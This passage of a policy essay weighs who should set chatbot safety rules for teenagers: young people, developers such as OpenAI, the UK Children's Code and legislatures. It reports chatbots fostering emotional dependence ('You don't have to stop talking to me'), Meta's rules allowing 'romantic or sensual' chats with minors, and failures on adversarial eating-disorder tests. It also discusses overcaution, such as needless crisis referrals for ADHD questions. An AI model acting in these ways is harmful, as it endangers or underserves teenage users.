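None of these studies tested conversations with a chatbot. If the girl asks at four in the afternoon how the pill works, she can read slowly, check the answer and come back tomorrow, with no friends watching, which resembles a calm decision. If she asks about dieting at one in the morning, after an hour of talking about losing her best friend, that looks much more like an emotional decision. Each reply arrives at once and prompts another message, much as each card in the game prompts another turn. Young Canadians discussing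 chatbots in a recent consultation talked about using apps "at two in the morning when they couldn't sleep", a youth fellow told an audience in Ottawa, according to the Canadian radio station CJME.

The same girl may therefore be a good judge of her needs in the afternoon and a poor one that night. An assistant can't tell these situations apart by her age. The research also weakens the case for a sharp line at 18. If self-control keeps developing into the twenties, a distressed 19-year-old may need some of the same care, although ChatGPT treats her as an adult.

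### A graded say

If teenagers' judgment is weaker in particular circumstances, adults have a reason to give it less weight in those circumstances, but not to deny teenagers any say. Reckess describes how the American Academy of Pediatrics applies this idea in medicine. The academy expects children to take on more responsibility for medical decisions as they develop, and tells doctors to respect a young patient's refusal when the treatment is neither urgent nor life-saving.

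For an assistant, this might mean that a 16-year-old could turn off break reminders and keep ordinary health questions private, but could not turn off crisis help. She might also choose in advance, while calm, which adult the assistant should alert in an emergency, such as an aunt she trusts more than her mother. Her judgment would then still count if she couldn't think clearly during the emergency.

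The main objection is that nobody can assess maturity on this scale. Lord Justice Parker, who ruled for Gillick in the Court of Appeal, called the child-by-child approach "singularly unattractive and impracticable", and he was talking about assessments by doctors and courts. Lord Scarman accepted some uncertainty in exchange for flexibility because a doctor would meet each girl. No doctor meets an assistant's users, so a developer would probably have to use age bands. OpenAI's Under-18 Principles cover everyone from 13 to 17. Giving 16- and 17-year-olds more control would fit the evidence on reasoning better, though some immature 17-year-olds would still get too much control and some very sensible 14-year-olds too little.

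### What teenagers ask for

Giving young people more say might not make the rules looser. For *Children's Wellbeing Online*, the survey report behind the UK summary, Savanta asked 4,550 people aged 16 to 21 about AI. Of these, 83% supported minimum ages for chatbots, compared with 84% of parents, and 90% supported limits on certain features, compared with 85% of parents. Restrictions on private or unmonitored conversations had the support of 46% of the young people and 43% of parents.

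However, many of those respondents were adults, and it is easier to support restrictions that apply to someone else. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds, 40% supported banning social media for under-16s, compared with 29% of the full sample, which included children as young as 10. Support for chatbot rules was also lower among 16- to 21-year-olds who chose to answer a separate public consultation, where 66% supported minimum ages and 74% supported limits on features.

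Younger teenagers had more influence at seven events in the same research, where more than 200 people aged 10 to 18 drew up their own proposals. Their most consistent practical demand was compulsory labels on AI-generated content. They also wanted schools to teach them about AI. One group in Newcastle proposed a government-backed health chatbot using only sources approved by the National Health Service. The group reasoned that young people already ask AI about their health, and that a better tool might be more realistic than trying to stop them. Savanta concluded that young people "are not asking to be left alone online".

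In Canada, 100 people aged 17 to 23 took part in four events between November 2025 and March 2026. They wanted the government to make companies address addictive chatbot design, according to Narcity's *Report calls for curbs on addictive AI chatbots*. Their proposals included letting users set how responsive and conversational a chatbot is. This combines a binding rule on companies with more control for users, which neither a ban nor a guardian's filter would provide.

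Ireland used youth juries modelled on citizens' assemblies, with 48 young people taking part in the final stage. In the Irish Examiner's *AI amplifies 'misinformation around dieting, mental health and politics', young people say*, the head of the National Youth Council of Ireland summed up their message as a wish not "to be left to figure this out alone".

These consultations are better evidence of what engaged young people want than of what all teenagers want. Wilton Park's *Young people's trust and participation* describes a meeting where young people said that organisers often invite the same individuals, which narrows the range of views. A boy who is afraid of his father is unlikely to say so at a public forum, and he may have the most to lose if an assistant alerts the wrong adult.

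## The case for developers advised by experts

Few guardians use the parental tools built into apps, and few teenagers take part in consultations, so most minors get whatever settings a developer has chosen. Developers can reasonably argue for keeping that role because they can see how many conversations go, correct a model within weeks, and pay for expert advice that most families could not get.

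### What developers can see and change

If the girl who asked how to lose weight fast gets a poor answer, she may not realise it was poor, and her mother will probably never know. OpenAI can find that answer among many similar ones and turn it into a test. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for models OpenAI released in August, explains that the company draws its hardest safety tests from real conversations and builds them around cases its existing models had not handled well.

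A developer can also look for warning signs that build up slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. It also describes a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. A classmate who knows about Saturday's weigh-in still understands this girl better than OpenAI does, but doesn't know how such conversations go for thousands of others. However, OpenAI sees only the conversation, so it can't tell whether she ate dinner afterwards.

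Developers can act much faster than lawmakers. OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles in December 2025 and revised them eight months later, while the FTC took 12 years between its last two revisions of the COPPA rule. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August 2026.

Fast changes can make a model worse as well as better. In one of OpenAI's tests, simulated users, not specifically teenagers, talk at length about self-harm. The share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 85% in the May version to 97% in the June version, then fell to 90% in the main August model. OpenAI calls the fall statistically significant but says it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users.

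In October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which has influenced its parental controls and alerts. A network of physicians also helps it evaluate how well its models recognise distress. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that OpenAI consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, when designing its newer family safety features. One of these features notifies a guardian when OpenAI has shut down a linked teenager's account over violent threats.

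OpenAI argues more broadly that teenagers need access to AI. It compares keeping them away until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. It also reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That figure does not show how many also use it for comfort, and it would include a girl who uses ChatGPT for chemistry one day and asks it about crash diets the next.

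### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI bases the principles on four commitments:

- The assistant should put a teenager's safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals.
- It should encourage support from people and trusted services offline.
- It should treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
- It should be open about what they can expect from it.

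These commitments can conflict. Telling the girl to talk to her mother encourages offline support, but she may find it condescending. Safety has priority over the other goals, but that does not settle which reply is safest, since a refusal might send her to a worse source.

The higher-risk areas are suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and body image, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit or graphic material, dangerous substances and activities, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In these areas the assistant should be more careful, suggest safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to find help offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

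The last area on the list covers secrecy on any topic. It could apply to the boy with a violent father, who might ask the assistant never to mention the beatings again. The principles give the assistant a reason to encourage him to tell an adult other than his father.

The scientific basis is fairly general. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* refers to research on how teenagers differ in risk perception, impulse control, susceptibility to peers and emotional regulation. These differences fit the evidence that teenagers reason well when calm and less well when upset. The research supports taking extra care with teenagers, but it does not show that these six areas are the right ones or that one standard suits everyone aged 13 to 17.

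The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, seems to want more than one standard. In a statement that OpenAI published with the principles, the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, asks developers for "a more protective approach for younger users". He also says adults should thoroughly supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them.

ChatGPT follows neither recommendation closely. A teenager can use it without linking a guardian's account, and its behaviour does not seem to vary with age between 13 and 17. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, compared accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics.

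In August 2026 OpenAI extended the principles from risky topics to the relationship between the teenager and the assistant. The December version already covered romantic roleplay. OpenAI now says ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with a minor, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Youth AI Safety Institute quotes more detailed rules from the revised text. The assistant should not start calling itself a user's friend, imply that it has a body, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if the roleplay isn't graphic.

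Under these rules, "I love our talks" is a bad reply even in a conversation about algebra. Ordinary sympathy is harder to judge. The institute objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" because they imply mental states. But a girl who has just described losing her best friend might find a reply without any such phrase cold, and stop talking before she mentions food.

### OpenAI's scores for its own models

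OpenAI published its first under-18 test results in the August system card. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Area | June: GPT-5.5 Instant | August: GPT-5.6 Sol | August: GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous activities, and goods or services with an age limit | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
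| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

If a score is the share of acceptable replies, as in the card's other safety tests, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's standards in about one in five eating-disorder cases, and the June model in more than one in three. OpenAI chose unusually hard cases, including some deliberate attempts to get a bad answer, and warns that the scores do not show how often the models fail in normal use.

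It is also unclear how much the models improved. OpenAI reports gains in two areas but adds that it found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. The eating-disorder score rose by 17 percentage points, which would normally be significant with about 50 independent pass-or-fail cases per model. Either OpenAI used very few cases or its statement about significance was too broad, and the card does not give the number of cases.

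OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI attributes Astra's more consistent behaviour to adding the teen safety rules to the main training process that shapes the model's behaviour. Of the two cheaper models that followed, GPT-6 Sol improved in all six areas and GPT-6 Luna in five.

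These scores mostly measure how often a model fails to avoid a harmful response. OpenAI separately tests whether its models refuse harmless requests, but the under-18 scores do not include such refusals. A model that refused to discuss food at all might score very well on eating disorders without helping the girl. OpenAI also wrote the standards and chose the cases, so a high score shows that the model follows OpenAI's risk judgment, which could still be wrong.

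### How Anthropic, Google and Meta differ

Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude but lets other companies build products for minors on its models. The girl might still use Claude through a study app that her school recommends.

Anthropic leaves much of the risk judgment to the company that runs the app, reasoning that it knows best how its users behave. Anthropic recommends measures such as age checks, content filters, monitoring and guidance for minors. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, a set of instructions that the app gives the model in every conversation, but it warns that these measures can fail. The company that runs the app must obey laws such as COPPA and tell users that they are talking to an AI.

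Anthropic says it audits these companies periodically. If it finds many violations at a company that has not adopted its recommendations, it may ask the company to adopt them. It may close the account if the company refuses or the violations continue. Some of the safeguards may therefore become compulsory only after violations have occurred.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ over fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec, generally favors training good judgment instead. It warns that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about helping the person.

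*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, from the child-safety benchmark korabench, found that models that more often suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult also tended to be safer overall. How often they did so alone accounted for 77% of the variation in safety scores, although the graders may simply have counted such suggestions as safe. But when the Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT for Teens 30 questions about ADHD that the institute's clinical experts thought needed no crisis resource, 27 of its replies included one. Teenagers who see helpline numbers that often may stop reading them.

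Google has tested models in the United States that use search history, YouTube viewing and account age to estimate whether someone is under 18, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*. Meta says it trains its AI not to have age-inappropriate discussions with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and to direct them to expert help.

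None of these approaches had solved the problem by late 2025. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and judged all four unsafe for the full range of mental health conditions that affect young people, although their replies to explicit talk of suicide had improved a lot. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, notes that all four did better on single questions than in longer conversations, where they missed warning signs. All four have since received newer models.

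### Expert advice and commercial interests

A developer that decides how dangerous a feature is may also make money from it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The announcement came hours after OpenAI had introduced its council on well-being, and it reportedly surprised his staff.

OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and every member opposed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says they objected partly because they thought that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would inevitably get past the age barrier. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy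 suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI is not "the elected moral police of the world". This is a reasonable argument about what adults may read, but it does not address the council's worry about minors. According to The Decoder, he also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. It said the feature was still coming. The council's objections may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI was evidently free to overrule its advisers, and the public knows about their opposition only because a newspaper reported it.

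Meta's own rules for its chatbots contained a harmful judgment about minors. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It later said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

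Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports Meta's reply to the unfavorable test results that Common Sense Media published that November. Meta said the test took place before "important updates to make AI safer for teens" and that it was always working to improve its protections.

In both cases a company had experts available and still made or planned something that many parents would reject. Fear of lawsuits can also make a company too cautious. More expert advice would not remove either incentive. Publishing the rules might help more. Meta permitted sensual conversations until a journalist saw the rule, and probably no company would have put that rule in a public specification.

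### What outsiders can check

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, Common Sense Media welcomed the idea of a separate service for minors but wanted evidence that it worked. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how easily a student could get around the homework reminders. They also asked how quickly alerts reach parents, how often the system fails to send one, how many families have linked accounts, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. They wondered whether teenagers would become attached to a warm voice they can customise, whatever the model says about its feelings.

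Outsiders can answer some of these questions by posing as teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had marked 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts in advance as needing a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral to a doctor.

ChatGPT handled a situation much like the girl's rather well. On a 13-year-old's account, it refused to give a minimum calorie count or instructions for losing weight quickly before a weigh-in. It warned that nearly fainting and having a fluttering heart after purging were physically dangerous, and urged the user several times to talk to her mother and a paediatrician.

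Other results were worse. On the 201 prompts that needed a crisis resource, the share of replies with a helpline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. On the depression prompts, it fell from 63% to 3%. The share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult, however, rose from 87% to 94%. Almost every reply to these prompts contained at least one question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

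OpenAI may have removed the questions to stop the assistant from prolonging conversations. If so, it also removed useful ones, such as asking a girl who has been purging whether she feels faint right now. A rule meant to prevent emotional dependence can therefore make a crisis harder to recognise, and someone has to decide which risk matters more.

The new rules about feelings had little visible effect. The institute gave ChatGPT 168 prompts about relationships and everyday life before and after the launch, and most of the replies were functionally identical. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour ("Probably deep blue"). When a user said that friends were worried about how much the user talked to it, it still replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI's score of 0.921 for emotional reliance looks much better, but the institute applied a stricter standard to different prompts,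 so both results may be accurate.

The institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and, according to Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids*, urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether. The test results alone do not justify that recommendation. The institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The product failed largely because it gave a crisis resource in less than 95% of cases, and the institute's choice of that threshold is a risk judgment. The institute also acknowledges that changes to the underlying model may explain some of the differences, and that it did not measure how well its reviewers agreed.

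OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's findings, saying that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI lists Common Sense Media among the organisations it works with.

Outside testers cannot answer all of Torney and Radesky's questions, because only OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts or could estimate how many real teenagers in danger never triggered an alert. The institute's experiment with alerts shows how little outsiders can learn. Its testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although parent accounts received four during several weeks of other testing.

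When OpenAI saw a draft of the results, it told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before any alert can go out. Under that rule, a mother who linked her daughter's account at eight in the evening could not have received an alert until about eleven, whatever her daughter wrote. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. OpenAI has since added the condition to its help pages.

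## The case for a regulator's standard: the UK Children's Code

OpenAI told outside testers about the three-hour wait before ChatGPT can send parental alerts only after seeing their results. A regulator with legal powers could have asked before the launch how the alerts worked and why a teenager in danger should have to wait. Supporters of a regulator's standard want a public body to ask every service that minors use these kinds of questions, and to penalise companies that can't answer them well.

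### Why a public body should decide

The main argument for a regulator's standard is accountability. OpenAI's council on well-being opposed adult mode, but OpenAI was free to ignore the council. A regulator gets its powers from an elected parliament, publishes its standards, and must defend its decisions in court if a company challenges them.

A general standard also protects minors whose guardians play no part. The 15-year-old gets the same protection whether her mother studies every setting or has never heard of parental controls. Even attentive parents find it hard to control how a service uses their children's data, and often their only real choice is to keep the child off it, according to *Age appropriate design* (2022), the current text of the Children's Code from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator.

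A regulator can also ask each service to examine its own risks, instead of writing one list of banned features for all of them. A spelling game and a companion chatbot both collect children's data, but a child is far more likely to tell the chatbot about an eating disorder. The drawback is that the company does much of the examining. The regulator also knows even less about this particular girl than her mother or OpenAI does.

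### Legal force and reach

Parliament ordered the Code in the Data Protection Act 2018. The ICO consulted parents, children, schools and technology companies, issued the Code in August 2020, and gave companies until September 2021 to conform.

The Code explains how existing data-protection law, mainly the UK GDPR, applies to children. It is not a new law, but the ICO must take it into account when judging whether a company has obeyed data-protection law, and so must the courts where it is relevant. A company that ignores the Code will therefore find it harder to show that it treated children's data fairly. The ICO can inspect a company, reprimand it or order it to change its practices. For serious breaches of the underlying law, it can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

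The Code applies to most online services that use personal data and that under-18s are more likely than not to use, including those designed for adults. Parliament chose this wording because laws elsewhere had covered only services designed for children and missed others that children used. Under COPPA, for example, a company with a general audience has duties only if it knows that a user is under 13.

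ChatGPT almost certainly falls within the Code, given how many British minors use chatbots. Claude's status is less clear, because Anthropic restricts it to adults. The ICO tells companies with adult-only services to focus on keeping children out. If a significant number get in anyway, the company must either conform to the Code or review its access restrictions.

Parliament also excluded "preventive or counselling services", so the Code may not cover an app that specifically offers counselling to children, even though it probably covers a general assistant that a lonely teenager uses for comfort.

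### The 15 standards

A company has to meet every standard that is relevant to its service. Nine of them mostly concern how it handles and explains data:

- Explain data use and house rules in language that suits the child's age.
- Do not use data in ways that evidence has shown to harm children's wellbeing.
- Uphold the company's own published rules.
- Collect and keep only the data that the service needs.
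- Do not disclose a child's data without a compelling reason.
- Switch location tracking off by default.
- Switch profiling off by default.
- Make connected toys and devices conform to the Code.
- Give children tools to exercise their data rights and report concerns.

The remaining six standards have more influence on whose judgment counts. They cover the best interests of the child, impact assessments, users' ages, default settings, parental controls and nudging.

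The ICO divides minors into five age bands: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. Companies may use other bands if they can justify them. The bands affect, for example, how a service should respond when a child tries to weaken a privacy setting. The ICO recommends telling an 8-year-old to leave the setting alone or get help from an adult. A 14-year-old should see a prompt to ask a trusted adult and to leave the setting alone if she is worried or confused. A 17-year-old may instead check with some "other source of trusted information". Teenagers gradually gain control over the decision, which fits the principle of evolving capacities better than OpenAI's single set of principles for ages 13 to 17.

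### What a company has to write down

Before launching a service that children are likely to use, a company must complete a data protection impact assessment. This is a written account of how the service uses data, how that could harm children, and how the company will reduce the risk. The company must repeat the assessment before making any significant change to the service.

The assessment must contain all three parts of a risk judgment: likelihood, severity and response. A risk can be high because some harm is very likely or because a serious harm is possible. The ICO also expects companies to be cautious about severity, since some children are less resilient than others. For harms connected with its use of data, OpenAI should therefore have recorded in a UK assessment the estimates that its Under-18 Principles leave out.

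The harms that a company must consider include unhealthy behaviour, compulsive use and lost sleep, but also "undue restriction on information", loss of autonomy and the undermining of parental authority. A developer whose filter blocked all teenagers' questions about food would therefore have to treat the blocking itself as a possible harm.

The company must also record which commercial interests it considered. The ICO expects larger companies to consult children or parents in most cases, and to justify any decision not to.

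### A chatbot that remembers and sends alerts

Suppose the 15-year-old lives in Britain, and her assistant remembers past conversations and can alert her mother. The developer's first duty is to treat her best interests as a primary consideration. The ICO defines these as "whatever is best for that individual child". They include her safety, health, privacy and access to information, and a say that grows with her maturity. The developer may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. Getting her to come back more often would therefore be a poor reason for the assistant to remember what she said about skipping dinner.

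This principle doesn't settle whether her mother should receive an alert. An alert may protect the girl but intrude on her privacy, and the ICO also asks companies to support parents in protecting their children. The more specific standards offer clearer guidance.

Under the Children's Code, a developer can either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risk or apply the Code's protections to everyone. The second option makes some mistakes about age matter much less. If memory is off by default for all users, a girl who entered a false birth year still gets that protection, and a maths tutor whom the system would have mistaken for a teenager can turn memory on. Uniform protections work less well for the content of replies, because an adult and a 15-year-old may need different answers about dieting.

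The Code requires default settings to be high privacy unless the developer can demonstrate a compelling reason otherwise. Using remembered conversations to predict a teenager's interests or moods probably also counts as profiling, which must be off by default with the same exception. The cautious design is therefore to leave memory off until the girl turns it on, and to explain briefly when she does what the assistant will keep. The Code also requires separate choices for separate parts of a service, so she might let the assistant remember her chemistry homework but not her quarrel with her best friend.

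Safety can be a reason to keep more data. An assistant can't detect a pattern of skipped meals over several weeks if it keeps no record of earlier conversations. The ICO accepts that companies may need to use personal data to protect children from harm, if the use is fair and proportionate. A developer could argue for keeping a small record used only for safety. The Code covers what a company infers about a child as well as what the child tells it, so an estimate that the girl may have an eating disorder would count as her personal data.

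Defaults matter because few people change them. In an Ofcom experiment with a mock social media platform, 95% of participants aged 13 and over still had the protective default settings on at the end, according to *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's July response to a national consultation. People may behave differently on a real platform, especially if a friend shows them how to turn a setting off.

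**Nudging.** A company may not use design tricks to lead children to give unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. On a website, the trick might be a large "yes" button beside a tiny "no". A chatbot might tell the girl that it could be a much better listener if she switched memory on. Asking whether she feels faint also collects personal data, but the assistant needs that answer to help her safely. The standard's wording doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that only keeps her talking for another hour, although the ban on harmful uses of data might.

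A service that lets parents monitor a child must show the child an obvious sign, such as a lit-up icon, while monitoring is active. The company should also tell parents about the child's right to privacy, according to the ICO's *11. Parental controls*. The ICO's audit guide, *Parental controls*, says hidden monitoring may breach both the GDPR's fairness rule and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In The National's *UK children to get right to know if parents are spying*, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, justified such a rule by saying that overly worried parents can easily do serious damage to a child's rights.

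ChatGPT's alerts are a borderline case, because the mother never sees the conversations. But OpenAI's systems check the girl's messages partly on her mother's behalf, so the girl should probably see a sign that alerts are on and know roughly what would trigger one. Some teenagers who see that sign will take their questions elsewhere. Secret alerts might catch more of these teenagers at first, but probably not once they heard about the alerts at school.

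The sign could be vital for the boy with a violent father, because he would know before typing that his father might be alerted. It would not stop his father from switching the alerts on. But an alert discloses information about the boy, and the data-sharing standard permits disclosure only for a compelling reason that takes account of his best interests. A developer that took this seriously would need a way to withhold an alert, or send it to another adult, when the guardian may be the danger.

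The monitoring standard therefore gives both guardians and teenagers some of what they want. It wouldn't by itself forbid the America First Policy Institute's alerts for words such as "depression", as long as the teenager knew about them.

### The Online Safety Act and the content of replies

Like COPPA, the Code governs data, not what a chatbot tells a minor. In the UK, chatbot replies fall under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. According to DSIT, the Act already covers the majority of the chatbots children use most. Providers of covered chatbots must act against illegal content and content harmful to children, including material that promotes or gives instructions for eating disorders.

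The Act covers some chatbots that search the internet or let users share what the chatbot produces. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, explains that the Act doesn't cover a standalone chatbot that writes its own replies without live search or sharing, even if the risk is similar. Because of this gap, when Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok in the same way.

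The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law at the end of April, gave ministers a power to close the gap, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. On 8 December 2026 DCMS opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power, and plans to bring regulations to Parliament in 2027. Companies that break the new duties could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

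These proposals concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide. Most bad dieting advice is legal, so a standalone chatbot that told the girl to eat 600 calories a day might remain outside the Act's rules on content harmful to children. ChatGPT would have to follow those rules because it can search the internet.

The government has also made some risk judgments itself. DSIT's June progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), announced that under-18s will lose access to chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. They will still be able to use general assistants, but users will have to prove they are adults before using sexually explicit features.

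In July the government added compulsory breaks for chatbot users under 18, mainly because it feared emotional attachment and excessive use. It has not decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be, and will take advice from an expert panel. It also promised action on harmful mental health advice, and may ban children from particular chatbots if other measures fail. Customer service chatbots will be exempt.

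The government plans to block 16- and 17-year-olds from social media between midnight and 6am by default, but will let them switch the restriction off because a compulsory curfew would take away their choice. DSIT mentions no such option for chatbot breaks, so a 17-year-old may be able to watch videos at 2am but have to take a break from using a chatbot for schoolwork. The government may think chatbots are riskier than social media, but it hasn't explained why it treats them differently.

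Companion chatbots may lead to further rules. In November, Ofcom published a discussion paper on them, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), along with its research on how they could affect online safety.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 81* (2025) put part of the Code's approach into the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, according to the business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, companies designing a service that children are likely to use have had to consider "children's higher protection matters". These are how best to protect and support children, that children may understand the risks less well than adults, and that their needs change with age. The children's charity 5Rights Foundation, in *New UK data law*, credits the amendment to its honorary president, Baroness Beeban Kidron.

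A company that already follows the Code probably meets the new duty, according to the ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children's personal information?*. The change matters more for a company that ignores children, because failing to consider their needs is now itself a breach. Previously, ignoring the Code made it harder for the company to show that it had obeyed the law. A company that considers children's needs but reaches a poor conclusion may still comply with this duty.

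The Act also complicated the regulator's job. It must now have regard to several other matters, including promoting innovation, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025). If a developer argued that switching memory off by default would ruin a useful product, the regulator would have to weigh that argument against teenagers' privacy.

The ICO updated its guidance on children's data in May 2026. By November, the new Information Commission had replaced the ICO, and a code of practice on AI was forthcoming, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

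### Has it worked?

Several large platforms changed their defaults shortly before the Code's deadline in September 2021. Instagram began making new accounts private for under-16s, and YouTube did the same for videos uploaded by 13- to 17-year-olds. The timing suggests the Code had some influence, but both companies were also under pressure in other countries, so it is hard to know how much.

The ICO has also applied the Code's approach to My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks for users aged 13 to 17. In response, Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, which the ICO accepted in May 2024, closing the case without a fine. By then the chatbot had been available for about a year.

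After two years of scrutiny, the ICO announced in October 2026 that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The changes include clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. None is specific to minors, and the ICO is still checking whether the companies keep their promises.

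The law firm Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) notes a focus on children in the ICO's recent enforcement. But enforcement and new settings are only indirect evidence that children are safer. Ofcom looked for a more direct effect of the Online Safety Act, whose child-safety duties began in July 2025, and found no significant change over the first nine months in the share of children who encountered harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). The finding does not measure the Code, and nine months is a short time for companies to rebuild their systems, but the result is a reason not to assume that a legal duty quickly changes what children see.

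### Who decides what is best for the child?

The most serious objection to the Code is that it may leave the decision with the company, as before. "Best interests" is vague enough that two conscientious psychologists could disagree about whether to alert the girl's mother. The company chooses which harms to study, estimates them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If it earns more when teenagers talk for longer, it has a reason to conclude that long conversations are harmless.

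The ICO requires a company to justify its conclusions in writing, and the company may have to defend them. The company should consider advice from independent experts, and the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children’s code* points companies to a best-interests self-assessment with templates. If a company identifies a high risk that it isn't reducing, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. The ICO is more likely to give a company time to correct a mistake if the company has documented its reasons well.

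This is a fairly good answer for default settings, where the company has to demonstrate a compelling reason for offering less privacy. A regulator can reject a weak reason without proving that anyone suffered harm. The answer is less convincing for other decisions, because a company has to consult the ICO only if it concludes that a high risk remains. A company that underestimates the risk can therefore proceed without consulting the ICO.

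Publishing the assessments would let teenagers, guardians and researchers challenge the estimates. The ICO calls publication good practice but does not require it. The girl and her mother can read OpenAI's Under-18 Principles online, but they may never find out how likely OpenAI thinks it is that a question like the girl's signals an eating disorder.

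## The case for legislatures: laws that list forbidden chatbot behaviour

Under the UK Children's Code, a developer estimates how likely its assistant is to harm a teenager and decides what to do about it. A legislature can take part of that decision away from the developer by banning specific behaviours by law. From 1 January 2027, for example, chatbots in New York may not promote disordered eating to a minor, however unlikely the developer thinks harm would be.

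### Why elected bodies should decide

A company can abandon its own rules whenever they become inconvenient, but it has to obey a statute, even if it has never published a model specification. At least in New York, it also can't use its terms of use to avoid liability, because the new law voids any contract clause that waives that liability or shifts it to someone else.

A legal minimum also protects minors whose guardians have never heard of it. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the state's latest chatbot law, argued that strict defaults help parents who can't keep up with every new parental control. Few families use the controls inside apps, so this probably describes most parents.

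States can already sue developers under general consumer-protection laws, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). But these cases usually begin after someone has been hurt. If a law lists the forbidden behaviours, developers know in advance what they must train their models not to do.

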